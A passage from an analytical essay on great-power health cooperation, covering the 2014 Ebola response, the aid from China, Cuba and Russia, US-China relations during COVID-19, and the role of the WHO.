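The Liberian estimates are not evidence that those units worked either, because they cover a period that ended ten days before the first one opened. They also cast doubt on a common defence of the American response. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Responding to Global Health Crises* treats the fact that the epidemic stayed far below the CDC's forecasts as a sign of success. But even with no treatment units or community care from 23 September, Washington and Meltzer's model produces only about 15,300 cases by the end of October, well short of the 23,000 forecast. Either the forecast was too high from the start or transmission had already begun to fall for other reasons.

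### What communities changed

People in the affected areas changed their habits as deaths mounted. In Liberia they stopped touching each other, put chlorinated water for handwashing outside buildings and travelled less. In Monrovia most residents obeyed an order to cremate the dead, although cremation was taboo. The field report *Epidemiological and Surveillance Response to Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in Lofa County* describes communities that at first buried their dead in secret and hid from contact tracers. The rapid rise in deaths made them reconsider how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

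Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, tested whether beds alone could explain the decline there. Their model matched the recorded cases well only when it included changes in people's behaviour. Funk and colleagues give beds a larger role, but also find that much of the rise in care-seeking came before the main health education campaign. This suggests that many people were reacting more to what they saw around them than to outside advice.

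Persuasion worked better than force. In August the Liberian government tried to quarantine West Point, a Monrovia slum of about 50,000 people. Residents clashed with security forces, and a 16-year-old boy died. The government then turned to dialogue, and later quarantines in Liberia were voluntary and included food. Officials also recruited traditional chiefs and gave some of them mobile phones to report suspected cases.

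The effects of behaviour and outside help are hard to separate because each made the other more effective. A family had little reason to report a sick relative when every ward was full. In *Ebola beds saved 40,000 in Sierra Leone*, Margaret Harris of the WHO argued that visible beds gave people a prospect of recovery and built trust in health workers. In Monrovia, recorded cases fell shortly after burial teams started work and large numbers of patients were isolated, although the teams collected less than half of all the dead.

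Later in the year, Liberian county teams with foreign support went to remote villages as soon as a case appeared. They traced contacts, isolated patients and arranged safe burials. A single case could lead to as many as 27 others before this approach, but to no more than four afterwards. Kailahun district in Sierra Leone had eliminated transmission by December using the same established methods, according to *Successful Control of Ebola Virus Disease*.

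Nyenswah and colleagues, who include CDC and WHO staff and Liberian officials who led the response, conclude that no single factor explains Liberia's success, and the evidence supports this. In Liberia, early beds, burial teams and changed behaviour turned the epidemic around before most of the American construction was finished. In Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later, added beds had more time to affect its course.

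### The delay and the military role

Just over six weeks passed between Malac's declaration of a disaster on 4 August and Obama's announcement, long enough for cases to double twice at the rate Ban described in September. The Pentagon's study found that officials in Washington kept control of many small decisions, which frustrated staff in Liberia. Its argument that the slow process did little harm because Ebola is not highly contagious is hard to accept. Kucharski and colleagues estimate that having beds in Sierra Leone four weeks earlier would have prevented 12,500 more cases, and most of the American units came too late for the worst of the epidemic.

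KFF points out in partial defence that American money and staff arrived within days of the first reports in March, but this early help was far too small once cases began to rise in June. The Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response (2018), which reviewed the US health department's work, also found faults in leadership, communication and logistics.

Critics of the military role object that the troops built wards when Liberia needed people to staff them. Many officials thought the American-built units had done less to stop the epidemic than cheap measures by residents, according to KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*. The ban on treating patients protected soldiers but left the most dangerous work to charities and to Liberians, who lost 192 health workers to confirmed Ebola.

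The best defense of the mission is that it did more than build hospitals. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the military's ability to move supplies had been critical, even though the hospital plan had largely failed. Liberia had one laboratory that could test for Ebola in July and ten by December, including some American military laboratories. Faster results let doctors separate Ebola patients from people with malaria or other fevers. But restrictions on American military flights made it harder to reach remote outbreaks late in the year.

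Malac thought the announcement itself mattered most. She said that Liberians had been in despair and that the change in mood was obvious within 24 hours. She was a senior American official praising an American operation, and no study has measured the announcement's effect. But the announcement fits the timing of the decline better than the treatment units do, because Liberians heard it just before cases peaked.

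The White House later asked 26 departments and agencies what they had learned. The official who led that review wrote in Majalla that both the American and the international systems would have risked collapse in a worse outbreak. In 2014 the world relied on one government able to act on a large scale, and it took until September to decide.

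## Working side by side: China, Cuba and Russia in West Africa

China, Cuba and Russia all sent health workers to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic. They cooperated with the United States if either side changed its plans because of the other. Russia worked in parallel with the Americans. Cuba's doctors joined the wider response mainly through the WHO. The Chinese and American governments cooperated, but their field teams mostly worked separately.

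China, Cuba and Russia each gave far less money than the United States. United Nations records for 2014, which Huang (2017) reproduces in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, list $1,763 million from the United States, $47 million from China and $21 million from Russia. Cuba, which gave staff rather than cash, is not on the list.

### Russia in Guinea

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, the same month that laboratories identified Ebola in Guinea. Guinea's government asked Russia for help. On 22 August a Russian transport plane flew two mobile laboratory units to Conakry, the capital, according to a presentation by Rospotrebnadzor (2016), the Russian public health agency. The team that went to run them had two epidemiologists, two bacteriologists, two virologists, an engineer and a driver (Popova, Safronov and colleagues, 2014, *Management and Performance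 of Diagnostic Investigations*). The virologists came from VECTOR, the centre that keeps Russia's smallpox virus.

The Russian laboratory had to show that its tests worked before it could join the international response. The Pasteur Institute in Dakar and a Guinean laboratory gave the Russians coded samples to test, and their results were accurate enough. As with Soviet smallpox vaccine, others could rely on Russian work because outsiders had checked it. In the three months to 26 November, the team tested 479 samples and found Ebola in 133.

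Popova and colleagues name the team's partners as Guinea's health ministry, the WHO, the United Nations, MSF and the Red Cross, and mention no American agency. Rospotrebnadzor gives almost the same list, and says one fault of the whole response was the large number of organisations acting independently.

Russia had its own reasons to choose Guinea. The Russian aluminium company RUSAL owned bauxite mines there, and the laboratory team's duties included protecting Russian citizens from Ebola. In January 2015 the laboratory moved to Kindia, 140 kilometres from Conakry, where RUSAL had set up a treatment and research centre on the site of a former Soviet-Guinean institute. The Russian defence ministry had begun flying in a 200-patient field hospital in November 2014, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Donates Field Hospital, Medical Supplies to Help Guinea Fight Ebola* (2014).

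The United States was concentrating on Liberia and Russia was working in Guinea, so the two countries acted in parallel and did not get in each other's way. But there is no evidence that Russia chose Guinea to avoid the Americans. Guinea's request and the Russian mines there are enough to explain the choice.

Individual Russians did work with Americans. At Tubmanburg in Liberia, the International Organization for Migration (IOM) ran a treatment unit funded by the United States and built by Liberian soldiers with American support. Its 24 international health workers came from Russia, the United States and several other countries. The IOM recruited them itself, so their presence is not evidence about relations between the two governments.

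### Cuban doctors and the American embargo

Cuba sent doctors and nurses, whom the response badly needed. On 12 September 2014 the WHO announced, in *Cuban medical team heading for Sierra Leone*, that 165 Cubans would go to that country. Another 53 went to Liberia and 38 to Guinea, for a total of 256, according to *Meet Cuban Ebola Fighters*, an interview in the journal MEDICC Review. VOA put the number in Liberia at 90, but the journal's figures are more reliable because they add up to the total given in other reports. Cuba had originally announced that it would send 461 people. A Cuban official said the rest would stay home until West Africa had enough facilities for them to work in, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Medical diplomacy* (2014).

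The WHO did most of the coordinating. Its experts gave the Cubans further training in Africa, and it paid each of them $250 a day for food, lodging and some extra pay. KSL's *US embargo stalled payment to Cuban Ebola doctors* reports that the American embargo on Cuba blocked payments dating back to October until the WHO obtained licences to transfer the money. The licences are the clearest sign that the United States changed anything to accommodate the Cuban mission, though they only removed an obstacle that its own embargo had created.

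The American and Cuban efforts came closest in Monrovia. VOA reported that some of the Cubans were to work in a field hospital connected to treatment units that USAID had paid for. ABC News later described Cuban staff putting on protective clothing at a unit on the defence ministry's site. The arrangement made sense for both countries, because the Americans needed staff for their buildings and the Cubans needed somewhere to work. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the United Nations, praised the Cubans and said that the two countries were working "side by side, as it were", but added that their efforts were separate, according to EFE's *U.S. praises Cuba's contribution to fight against Ebola* (2014).

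American and Cuban officials also met more openly than usual. The two countries had no embassies with each other, only lower-ranking missions. In October the head of the Cuban mission in Washington attended a State Department briefing on Ebola, where Secretary of State John Kerry praised Cuba's contribution. The following week the head of the American mission in Havana took part in a foreign ministers' briefing, as Weinberg (2014) reports in *Despite Diplomatic Friction, US and Cuba Working Together Against Ebola*.

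At the end of October, Nelson Arboleda, the CDC's director for Central America, attended a technical meeting in Havana of 254 specialists from 32 countries, according to OnCubaNews' *US official attends meeting on Ebola in Havana* (2014). The meeting was about preparing the Americas for Ebola, not about dividing up work in Africa. It grew out of a summit of ALBA, a left-wing alliance of Latin American and Caribbean states.

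Washington was reluctant to call any of this cooperation. Fidel Castro, the former Cuban president, had said that Cuba would "gladly cooperate" with American personnel. A State Department spokeswoman, Marie Harf, would not say whether the United States would do the same, according to Ortiz (2014) in *USA speaks on Cuba´s proposal against Ebola*. Even Arboleda's visit angered some members of Congress. One of them, Mario Díaz-Balart of Florida, said the United States did not belong at such a meeting and accused Cuba of using forced labour, Reyes writes in *Could Ebola Improve US-Cuban Relations?*

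The United States and Cuba had worked together more closely after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Cuban doctors there received American medical supplies, and officials discussed a new rural hospital with Cuban staff and American equipment, but the plan failed. Reyes links the failure to an American programme, unwelcome in Havana, that made it easy for Cuban medical workers abroad to emigrate to the United States. Nobody has documented a similar joint project in West Africa, where the two governments exchanged information and compliments and the WHO made the practical arrangements.

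### Did Ebola help restore relations with Cuba?

On 17 December 2014 Obama and the Cuban president, Raúl Castro, announced that their countries would restore diplomatic relations after almost 54 years. Nobody appears to have shown that Ebola contributed to this, and it is unlikely to have been a main cause, because the two governments began secret talks in June 2013, about six months before the first known patient of the epidemic died in Guinea.

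Kornbluh and LeoGrande (2015), who reconstructed the talks for the magazine Mother Jones, give most of the credit to Obama's determination. They also list changing opinion among Cuban Americans, economic reform in Cuba, pressure from Latin American leaders and the help of Pope Francis, but not Ebola. Earlier in their account, though, cooperation on disaster relief in Haiti gave officials an opening to discuss the prisoners each country wanted back.

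The talks between the United States and Cuba may instead have encouraged their cooperation on Ebola. In late October, while American officials were publicly praising Cuban doctors, the pope was inviting the negotiators to Rome to settle the final terms. Few people in Washington knew about the talks, but those who did had good reason not to offend Havana. This is speculation, but it fits the dates at least as well as the idea that Ebola brought the two sides together.

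In his announcement, Obama cited the Cuban health workers in Africa as an example of the countries' shared interests and said that American and Cuban health workers "should work side by side", according to the White House's *Statement by the President on Cuba Policy Changes*. This was a wish rather than an existing arrangement. President Donald Trump reversed much of Obama's opening to Cuba in 2017, and relations were still strained in December 2024, according to The World's *Ten years after Washington's historic deal with Havana, Cuba remains adrift* (2024).

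### American requests and Chinese aid

China gave more than Cuba or Russia and had much more contact with the American government. Huang reports that it offered about $123 million in four rounds of aid between April and October 2014. The United Nations figure is lower, but it leaves out staff and many donated goods. About 1,200 Chinese health workers and experts eventually went to West Africa. Huang argues that China's contribution looks more impressive when adjusted for income per person. However, this method favors populous countries because it divides a country's total aid by its average income per person.

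American officials had asked China to do more. Gayle Smith, who led the Ebola work at the White House's National Security Council, describes the exchanges in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*. In September 2014 Susan Rice, the national security adviser, pressed for more Chinese aid during a visit to Beijing. Later that month President Xi Jinping endorsed a larger response. Smith and a colleague then visited Cui Tiankai, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, and showed him a CDC graph of how fast the epidemic could grow.

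The Americans particularly wanted mobile laboratories, so that people could be tested in rural areas and fewer would carry the virus into crowded cities. In November Cui visited the White House with a photograph of American troops unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes.

This is evidence of cooperation, because the United States asked for something specific and China then supplied it. It is less certain that China did so because of the request. China had already sent aid in April and August, and Huang gives several other reasons for it to help. China accounted for 47% of Sierra Leone's trade, about 20,000 Chinese citizens lived in the affected countries that summer, and Beijing was due to host a summit of Pacific leaders in November. Obama had also complained publicly that China was doing too little, and Huang finds that China increased its aid quickly after such criticism. American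 pressure therefore probably affected how much China gave and when, more than whether it gave anything.

Smith wrote years later and is not exact about dates, placing Obama's announcement of the troop deployment in late September, although Obama made it on the 16th. Smith's main claim is easier to accept because Rice (2020) gives a similar account in *Six Crises*, describing an agreement between the two countries to take complementary steps.

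The United States and China kept their work on Ebola separate from their disputes over Taiwan, trade, cybersecurity and human rights. According to Smith, the instruction to approach China came from the people responsible for ending the epidemic, not from those responsible for China policy, and politics stayed out of operational discussions. American officials could ask China for a laboratory without first settling a wider dispute.

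### American and Chinese teams in the field

In West Africa, the best-documented practical help was at airports. Huang cites a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who said that the US Air Force provided large forklifts to unload Chinese supplies in Liberia. This fits the photograph that Cui showed at the White House. Huang also reports that Chinese soldiers trained a Liberian engineering company, which helped the US Army build a treatment centre.

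Scientists may have worked together more closely. A Chinese laboratory team of 59 left for Sierra Leone in September, and its mobile laboratory reportedly tested a fifth of the country's samples. Rice and Smith both recall American and Chinese experts working together in Sierra Leone, and Rice says they worked at a Chinese laboratory. Smith does not say how many there were, what they did or whether the Americans were CDC staff. The recollections of two senior officials are good evidence that the experts worked together, but not that the collaboration was large or important.

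The armed forces worked together less. Smith writes that there was "no practical coordination" between American and Chinese troops on the ground, although both attended the same planning meetings. That is too sweeping, since the unloading of Chinese planes was an exception. But Smith argues for more cooperation and so had no reason to understate what there was. Huang found no indication that Chinese military medics worked closely with their American or British counterparts.

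China's treatment unit in Liberia illustrates this separation. In mid-November a military medical team of 163 left Beijing to run a 100-bed hospital at a stadium in Monrovia, according to China's National Health Commission in *Army medics join Ebola battle* (2014). The unit cost $41 million, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. At the time, many of the planned American units still had no staff. Under a joint plan, Chinese medics might have staffed some of them. Instead, China built its own unit after new cases in Liberia had already peaked, and its staff had confirmed only ten Ebola cases there by March 2015.

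Chinese state media used the separation to China's advantage. Global Times' *China tackles Ebola in Liberia* (2014) pointed out that the United States had built treatment centres without sending people to operate them, while China would do both. The Express Tribune noted that Beijing had recently been criticised for doing too little, so it had a reason to stress the contrast. The comparison was fair, because American troops were under orders not to treat patients. But it suggests that each government wanted separate credit, which would have been harder to claim for a shared hospital.

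### Support for the Africa CDC

According to Smith, the United States and China continued to cooperate on Ebola for about two years after 2014. China took part in the Global Health Security Agenda, an American-led effort to help poorer countries detect and stop outbreaks. In 2016 public health was one of two priorities at the two governments' development talks.

The United States and China also both supported the new Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency. Smith writes that in 2016, "though separately", they signed memoranda in support of it. This could mean that each government signed its own agreement, or only that the signing was separate from the development talks. If each signed alone, they may have acted in parallel rather than together.

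In Smith's judgement, the agency played a vital role in Africa during COVID-19. It belonged to the African Union, so its work did not depend on good relations between the United States and China. Smith writes that cooperation between the two countries had already declined by the time Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018.

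## Why COVID-19 did not bring the United States and China together

Health cooperation between the United States and China was already declining when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. The two governments still exchanged offers of help for a few weeks, but by the spring of 2020 each was blaming the other, and they never set up a joint programme against the disease.

### Health ties before 2020

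The United States and China had their closest health ties after SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China in 2003. American and Chinese health agencies agreed in 2005 to work together on new infectious diseases, and American specialists helped China train epidemiologists and track influenza. *US-China Health Relations During COVID-19* (Kaufman and Gallo, 2024) reports that some experts call these years a "golden age".

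The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, dates the first trouble in that relationship to the later Obama years. American officials told her they had begun to suspect China's reasons for wanting biological samples from the Africa CDC project. She found no public evidence for the suspicion.

The 2005 agreement expired in 2017 after the governments failed to agree on new terms. President Trump ended the high-level dialogue that had covered health, and the directors of the two countries' disease agencies stopped holding their annual meeting. China also reduced its cooperation in 2018, when it withheld samples of the H7N9 bird flu virus, which it had always shared before, and began requiring data from international research to pass through government centres. The broader agreement on scientific cooperation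 lapsed for 18 months, and the governments renewed it only shortly before the pandemic.

The American CDC had 47 staff in China in March 2019, including eight Americans, and 14 in December, including three Americans, according to its own figures, reported in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020). The programme for detecting new outbreaks had four Americans in 2017 and none by the end of 2019. One American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease agency left in July 2019, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020) gives almost the same totals but counts the fall from January 2017. If Greenberg's dates are right, most of the fall came in the nine months before the outbreak.

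Rivalry was only one cause of the cuts. Congress had funded the outbreak programme with about $600 million after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and that money ran out in 2019. The CDC said that China's "excellent technical capability" had made the epidemiologist's post unnecessary. But an American official told Taylor that the White House saw the health relationship as one-sided and had pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China. USAID closed its Beijing office in 2019, partly because Chinese officials had become much harder to meet.

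Experts disagree about whether more staff would have helped. Tom Frieden, the former CDC director, told Greenberg that with more staff Washington might have learned of the outbreak sooner. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Taylor that the problem was Chinese censorship. Kaufman and Gallo also doubt that a larger office would have changed much, since China was already restricting samples. The cuts are therefore better evidence that the relationship had weakened than that the United States missed a chance to stop the virus.

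Some contact between the two countries survived. The heads of the American and Chinese CDCs spoke by telephone on 3 January 2020, and three days later the American director, Robert Redfield, offered help. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. A former State Department official recalled in a statement published by the think tank CNAS (2023) that the department's early work included offering China help and seeking reliable information. In February the United States sent nearly 18 tons of medical supplies, and an American expert joined a WHO mission to China. But China did not admit a separate American team, and the few Americans left in the CDC's Beijing office had no regular contact with their Chinese counterparts.

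### What was different about COVID-19

| | Smallpox | Ebola in 2014 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it spread | Mostly poor countries; both superpowers were free of it | West Africa, with a few cases elsewhere | China, then the United States within about three weeks |
| Politics at home | Credit for helping others | Alarm over a few imported cases | Blame for deaths and lockdowns |
| Supplies | Donors had enough vaccine for themselves | Donors could spare beds and laboratories | Masks, tests and later vaccines were short everywhere |
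| Vaccine at the start | Yes | No | No |

Smallpox and Ebola were spreading in third countries, most of which wanted outside help. Neither effort depended on one rival letting the other inspect an outbreak on its own soil. The closest case was the 1971 smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, which the Soviet Union hid. In 2020 American experts needed China's permission to see the outbreak, and the Chinese government had reason to be embarrassed, because local officials had accused a Wuhan doctor of spreading rumours when he raised the alarm. The United States confirmed its own first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and soon needed the kind of staff and equipment at home that it had sent to Liberia in 2014.

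Domestic politics also made cooperation much harder than it had been on smallpox, when nobody blamed Lyndon Johnson for cases in India. By early May 2020, according to CNN (2020), COVID-19 had killed more than 275,000 people, over a quarter of them Americans. Trump faced an election that November. The Chinese government punished more than 300 people in Wuhan and the surrounding province over the early response, Seligsohn writes. Each government could deflect criticism by blaming the other, and a joint programme would have meant vouching for the partner it was accusing. The Trump administration expressed goodwill towards China in January but was openly critical by April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020).

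Shortages set the United States and China against each other. The Soviet Union had been able to send smallpox vaccine to India without depriving its own citizens, but in early 2020 a mask sent abroad was one fewer for a hospital at home. The United States relied heavily on China for protective equipment, and Kaufman and Gallo argue that American tariffs imposed in 2018 on Chinese masks, gloves and thermometers made it harder to import them in the first weeks of the pandemic. Allies competed as well. In March 2020 Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union.

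The United States and China still worked separately once they had vaccine to give away, which shortage does not explain. The largest recipients of American donations were Pakistan, with 42.6 million doses, and Bangladesh, with 38.4 million. The largest recipients of Chinese donations were Cambodia and Myanmar, with 11 million each. Kaufman and Gallo link these donations to competition for influence. In late 2022, as the virus spread after China lifted its restrictions, the Chinese government turned down an American offer of vaccines more effective than its own.

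The lack of a vaccine at the start mattered less than it might seem, since other countries helped fight Ebola in 2014 without one. Rivals had even developed a vaccine together. In the 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin sent his strains of poliovirus to Mikhail Chumakov in the Soviet Union, who used them to make an oral vaccine and tested it on 10 million children in 1959, according to a Newsday article by four members of a Stanford forum. But Americans already had another polio vaccine, so sharing the strains did not leave them unprotected. In 2020, by contrast, the first country to produce a COVID-19 vaccine stood to save its own people first and gain prestige abroad.

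### The Security Council takes 100 days

On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the virus. The Security Council backed the appeal only on 1 July, in Resolution 2532. By then the WHO had counted more than 10 million cases and 503,862 deaths, according to the UN News report *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020).

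| | Resolution 2177 on Ebola | Resolution 2532 on COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the request or appeal to the vote | 20 | 100 |
| Days from the WHO's emergency declaration to the vote | 41 | 153 |
| Who led | United States | France and Tunisia |
| Description of the disease | A threat to international peace and security | "Likely to endanger" peace and security |
| The WHO | Urges states to follow its recommendations | No mention |

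The contrast almost disappears if one counts from when each outbreak was identified. In 2014 the Council acted 181 days after laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea, and in 2020 it acted 183 days after the WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan. The Council responded quickly to Ebola once it was asked to act, but the epidemic was out of control by then.

The delay in 2020 came mainly from a dispute between the United States and China over the resolution's wording. China wanted it to mention the WHO. On 8 May the United States blocked a compromise that referred only to the UN's "specialized health agencies", CNN reported. The State Department accused China of using the text to spread a false account of its own conduct. The United States wanted either a plain call for a ceasefire or a broader resolution that also dealt with transparency. It had blocked similar statements of unity at the G7 and G20.

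Pavone's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* adds that the United States and Russia worried that a ceasefire might hamper their military operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. The final text therefore exempted operations against groups such as Islamic State. Pavone argues that the drafters could have kept a reference to the WHO and called a vote anyway, because a veto does not apply to recommendations. This argument is doubtful, since the UN Charter exempts only procedural votes from the veto.

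The resolution called for a pause of at least 90 days in armed conflicts, but had little effect on the fighting. A month later, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that Guterres's ceasefire appeal had failed, and he repeated it in September. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, suggested that an earlier vote might have helped. Pavone points out that the Council could also have threatened sanctions or other measures against those who kept fighting, but the resolution did not.

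### The break with the WHO

Trump halted American funding for the WHO on 14 April 2020, pending a review. He accused the organisation of favouring China and mismanaging the pandemic. On 18 May he gave it 30 days to commit to major reforms. On 29 May he announced that the United States was ending the relationship, and on 6 July his administration gave formal notice of withdrawal, to take effect a year later. These dates come from *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020), published by the American Society of International Law.

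The United States owed the WHO about $120.5 million in dues for 2020, or 22% of the organization's core budget, and had paid less than half. It had also given an average of $262 million a year in voluntary funds. The administration moved $62.2 million of the unpaid dues to the UN's general budget and began recalling American health officials who worked at the WHO, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department still promised up to $108 million for selected work, such as polio eradication and vaccination.

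Some of Trump's criticism had a basis. In January the WHO had passed on a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and that finding proved badly wrong. But Trump falsely said the WHO had announced that the virus could not spread this way. The WHO also had no power to enter China without permission, and Seligsohn points out that it got a faster response from Beijing than it had during SARS.

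President Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day he took office, in a letter that the United Nations (2021) circulated. The United States withdrew in January 2026, after Trump gave a second notice.

### Proposals modelled on smallpox

Several writers argued that if the United States could work with the Soviet Union against smallpox, it could work with China against COVID-19. In May 2020, *A Healthy Dose of Realism*, by Frank Smith, a security specialist at the US Naval War College, called for a "great-power concert" in which Washington and Beijing would coordinate travel rules, medical supply production, and vaccine development and distribution. Smith thought they could bypass the WHO if necessary. He argued that the plan did not require good faith, because the Soviet Union had helped eradicate smallpox while keeping the virus as a weapon.

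Smith recognised that the United States and the Soviet Union had both been free of smallpox at home, while the United States and China both had large outbreaks of COVID-19. He expected these outbreaks to strengthen the two countries' common interest. The outbreaks did give both countries a reason to want the pandemic over, but also led them to compete for the same supplies and look for somebody to blame.

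That August, Haynes and Li made a more modest proposal in *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox*. They assumed that the two countries would not develop a vaccine together and suggested that the two CDCs set up task forces to distribute one to poor countries, working with private companies on production and transport. They expected Washington's hardening policy towards China and Western fears of vaccine technology theft to make this difficult. They also suggested that a senior CDC official could resist the president's nationalistic approach. Henderson had never needed to do that, because Johnson had already committed the United States to eradication.

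Neither government adopted these plans. In April 2021, *US–China health exchange and collaboration following COVID-19*, a paper in *The Lancet* by American and Chinese health experts, called again for joint work, but no joint vaccine programme followed.

The smallpox precedent was less helpful than it looked. The Soviet offer of 1958 took more than eight years to become a properly funded campaign, while the 2020 proposals had to produce results within months. Many state laboratories could make the old smallpox vaccine to one published standard, but the leading COVID-19 vaccines were new, and companies held the rights to several of them. Regulators in mainland China never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use, so a joint task force would have had to distribute vaccines that China did not accept at home.

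### Rivalry, leaders or the disease

If health cooperation depended on the state of the rivalry, it should rise and fall with relations in general. The loss of American-Chinese ties after 2017 fits this pattern, as does the absence of joint vaccine work between the United States and Russia. The United States had suspended the two countries' joint commission, which covered health among other subjects, in 2014 over Ukraine.

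Hostility alone does not explain why the United States and China failed to cooperate on COVID-19, since the United States and the Soviet Union were also hostile when they worked together against smallpox. The superpowers had come close to nuclear war in 1962, and the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops while Soviet and American doctors worked together. Rivalry also does not easily explain why Washington's tone changed between January and April 2020, since relations with Beijing were already poor in January. Whether relations are improving or worsening may matter more than how good they are. The Soviet Union proposed eradication during a thaw, whereas American-Chinese relations had been getting worse for several years before COVID-19.

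If the United States and China failed to cooperate because of their leaders, other leaders would have chosen differently, and replacing those in office would restore cooperation. Trump's break with the WHO is the best evidence for this explanation. Other governments also had serious outbreaks, and officials from the European Union, Iran and Russia criticised his halt to WHO funding, so the pandemic did not force his decision. By contrast, during the 2014 Ebola response, Obama's officials asked China for laboratories and received them.

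Xi Jinping led China in both 2014 and 2020, and Biden's arrival changed less than we would expect if leaders were the main obstacle to cooperation. The directors of the two countries' CDCs resumed their annual meeting in January 2022, and later that year both countries backed a World Trade Organization decision that eased patent rules on COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries. But Biden ordered a 90-day intelligence review of the virus's origins, after which the White House accused China of withholding information. China also continued to refuse American vaccines.

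If cooperation failed because of the nature of the disease, friendly governments should have struggled to cooperate too, and the United States and China should have cooperated on outbreaks that were easier to control. The European export restrictions support the first prediction, and SARS supports the second. Chinese officials hid SARS cases for months, but after Beijing admitted the scale of its outbreak in April 2003, about 40 American CDC staff went to work in the WHO's office there. They entered on UN documents, which made their presence easier for China to accept. SARS was easier to contain than COVID-19 because patients spread it mainly when they were visibly ill. The outbreak was over by July and killed nobody in the United States.

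This explanation fits the 2009 swine flu less well. That disease spread quickly through the air, reached both countries and had no vaccine at first, yet Kaufman and Gallo list it among the outbreaks on which the two countries worked together. But it killed an estimated 189,000 people worldwide, far fewer than COVID-19, so governments had less to be blamed for. The characteristics of COVID-19 also don't explain why the United States and China spent weeks arguing over whether a ceasefire resolution could mention the WHO.

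COVID-19 would probably have made a joint programme on the scale of the smallpox campaign difficult under any leaders, because both governments needed the same supplies at once and had deaths at home to explain. Smaller steps were still possible, such as regular contact between the American and Chinese CDCs or a quick vote in the UN Security Council. Poor relations and the leaders' own decisions better explain why those did not happen. How much each factor contributed is uncertain, because the rivalry, the American president and the disease were all different from 2014.

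## Whether rivals need a shared body such as the WHO

In 2020 the United States and China spent weeks arguing over whether a UN resolution could mention the WHO, and the United States has since left the organisation. How much this harms future cooperation depends on whether rivals need a shared body.

The argument that rivals need a shared body is that a neutral organisation gives them three things they cannot easily give each other. It provides a forum where they can meet and agree on plans. It has staff whom countries will admit even when they would turn away a rival's officials. It can also take the credit for a success, which neither rival would willingly grant to the other. Manela argues that the WHO gave the smallpox campaign a neutral space and, perhaps more importantly, a "neutral receptacle for the credit". Calling such a body necessary is a strong claim, because it means the rivals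 would not have cooperated without it.

### What the WHO gave the smallpox campaign

The WHO clearly mattered as a forum, because Zhdanov made his proposal at one World Health Assembly and Henderson won Soviet support at another. Manela adds that the WHO's existence encouraged governments to see smallpox as one worldwide problem. Before international health organisations existed, states mostly signed quarantine treaties, which treated disease as something for each country to keep out. But this forum did not make the superpowers cooperate. For several years they met at the Assembly while each backed a different campaign.

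Few of the smallpox programme's staff were career WHO employees. Governments lent most of them, including Russians, Swiss, Czechs, Egyptians, Indians and Pakistanis, and the programme hired others directly. The WHO's contribution was their status as international officials. The best evidence that this status matters comes from China, which let in American CDC staff on UN documents during SARS. In early 2020 it accepted an American on a WHO mission but not a separate American team.

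The argument about credit is the hardest to test, because nobody has produced a document in which either superpower refused to join a programme that the other would get credit for. The indirect evidence fits the argument. Each superpower at first held back from a campaign that people associated with the other, and both later contributed heavily to one that succeeded in the WHO's name. But the United States had other reasons to change its mind, such as the failure of malaria eradication.

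### The WHO as an obstacle

The WHO's own leaders were among the campaign's opponents. Candau and many officials in the regional offices doubted that eradication was possible. They thought the WHO should help poor countries build basic health services instead of attacking one disease at a time. As the funded campaign began, two of Candau's deputies told the regional offices that permanent health services should have the highest priority, and asked staff to consider using smallpox resources to strengthen them. This was a reasonable view of what poor countries needed, but acting on it could have used up much of the campaign's small budget before the work had properly started.

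Manela concludes that the WHO was sometimes an obstacle as an organisation but was indispensable as a place for the superpowers to work together. A neutral body can be valuable to rivals even if it does not manage the work well.

In an emergency, though, poor management can kill people. The WHO was slow to declare an international health emergency over Ebola in 2014. It took even longer, almost a year, over an outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2018, because its expert committee at first judged that the outbreak did not threaten other countries enough, according to KFF. The United States led much of the 2014 response without waiting for the WHO, but it was also the largest donor to the WHO's Ebola work, giving $73.9 million.

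Rivals do not need a shared body for every kind of cooperation. They helped each other directly with the polio vaccine in the 1950s and the Chinese laboratories in 2014, but each case involved a specific request or gift. The smallpox campaign needed access to dozens of countries for more than a decade, and then evidence from every country that the disease had gone. Two superpowers probably could not have arranged that alone.

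Both rivals also have to accept that the body is neutral, which can be difficult. The Soviet Union walked out of the WHO in the late 1940s partly over American influence, and in 2020 the United States accused it of favouring China. Rivals are most likely to lose faith in a shared organisation when relations are bad, which is also when they most need one.

### Ebola in 2026

The current Ebola epidemic is a hard test of the claim because it began after the United States left the WHO. The American government considers its membership to have ended in January 2026, while KFF dates the departure to 2025, when the government gave notice.

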